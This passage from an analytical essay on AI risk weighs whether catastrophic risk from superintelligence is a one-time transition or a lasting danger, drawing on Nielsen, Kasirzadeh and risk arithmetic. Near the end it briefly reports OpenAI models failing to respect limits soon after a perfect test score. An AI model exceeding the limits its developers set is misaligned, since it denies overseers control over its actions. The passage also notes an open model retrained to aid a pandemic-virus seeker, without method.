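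One objection is that past societies have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the world also recovered from Covid-19, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that they become permanent. The 2040 story also needs a very large trigger, simultaneous attacks on three continents. Kasirzadeh offers the story as an illustration, gives no probabilities, and leaves computer simulations of the idea to later work.

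### One transition or a lasting risk

People who expect a single transition can accept everything in the 2026 record. In their view, today's releases are preparation for the launch that matters, and developers learn from each one how to make that launch more likely to succeed. A superintelligence that shared human aims could then prevent other catastrophes, as McAleese suggests, and could help make its own successors safe. If an alignment method's success depends on a general fact, one success would also be strong evidence that the method will work again.

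The physicist Michael Nielsen disagrees. In *Which Future?* (2026), he argues that civilisation must solve the alignment problem "over and over again", and that even AI systems that had replaced humanity would have to worry about their own successors. He thinks the danger comes from what deep knowledge of nature makes possible. An AI that does exactly what its users want would still speed up the discovery of new weapons, and someone else can always build a version without safeguards. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to be far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

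Nielsen warns against mistaking a quiet period for the end of a danger. No country has used nuclear weapons in war for 81 years, but even if the yearly chance were 1%, there would be a 44% chance of a quiet period that long (own arithmetic). His argument is weakest if a superintelligence could stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. Nielsen would not welcome that outcome, since he fears that safety through surveillance could lead to authoritarian rule. Such rule might be one of the long bad futures that Pettigrew's donor wants to avoid.

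The disagreement affects the standard choice more than the chooser's attitude to risk does. With a yearly risk and a discount rate of 0.1% each, the highest acceptable risk for a gamble that ends the yearly risk for good was 50% for an expected-value maximiser and 42% for a chooser with r(x) = x². If the gamble removes the yearly risk for only ten years, after which society must take the same gamble again, the highest acceptable risk is about 1% for both (own arithmetic), because a 1% risk every decade is nearly the same as a 0.1% risk every year.

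If a safety method kept working, without changes, on new models that different companies had trained in different ways, that would suggest the risk belongs to a single transition. So would a lead, or an enforceable agreement between countries, strong enough to stop others from building dangerous systems. Repeated failures of a property that developers thought they had secured would suggest a lasting risk, as would close competition between developers who cannot stop one another.

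The 2026 evidence leans towards a lasting risk, at least for now. OpenAI had trouble getting its models to respect limits soon after a perfect test score. Amodei says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. Neither point shows what a superintelligence could do. But anyone who justifies a large risk now by the safety that will follow has to explain how the first success would stop a developer six months behind.
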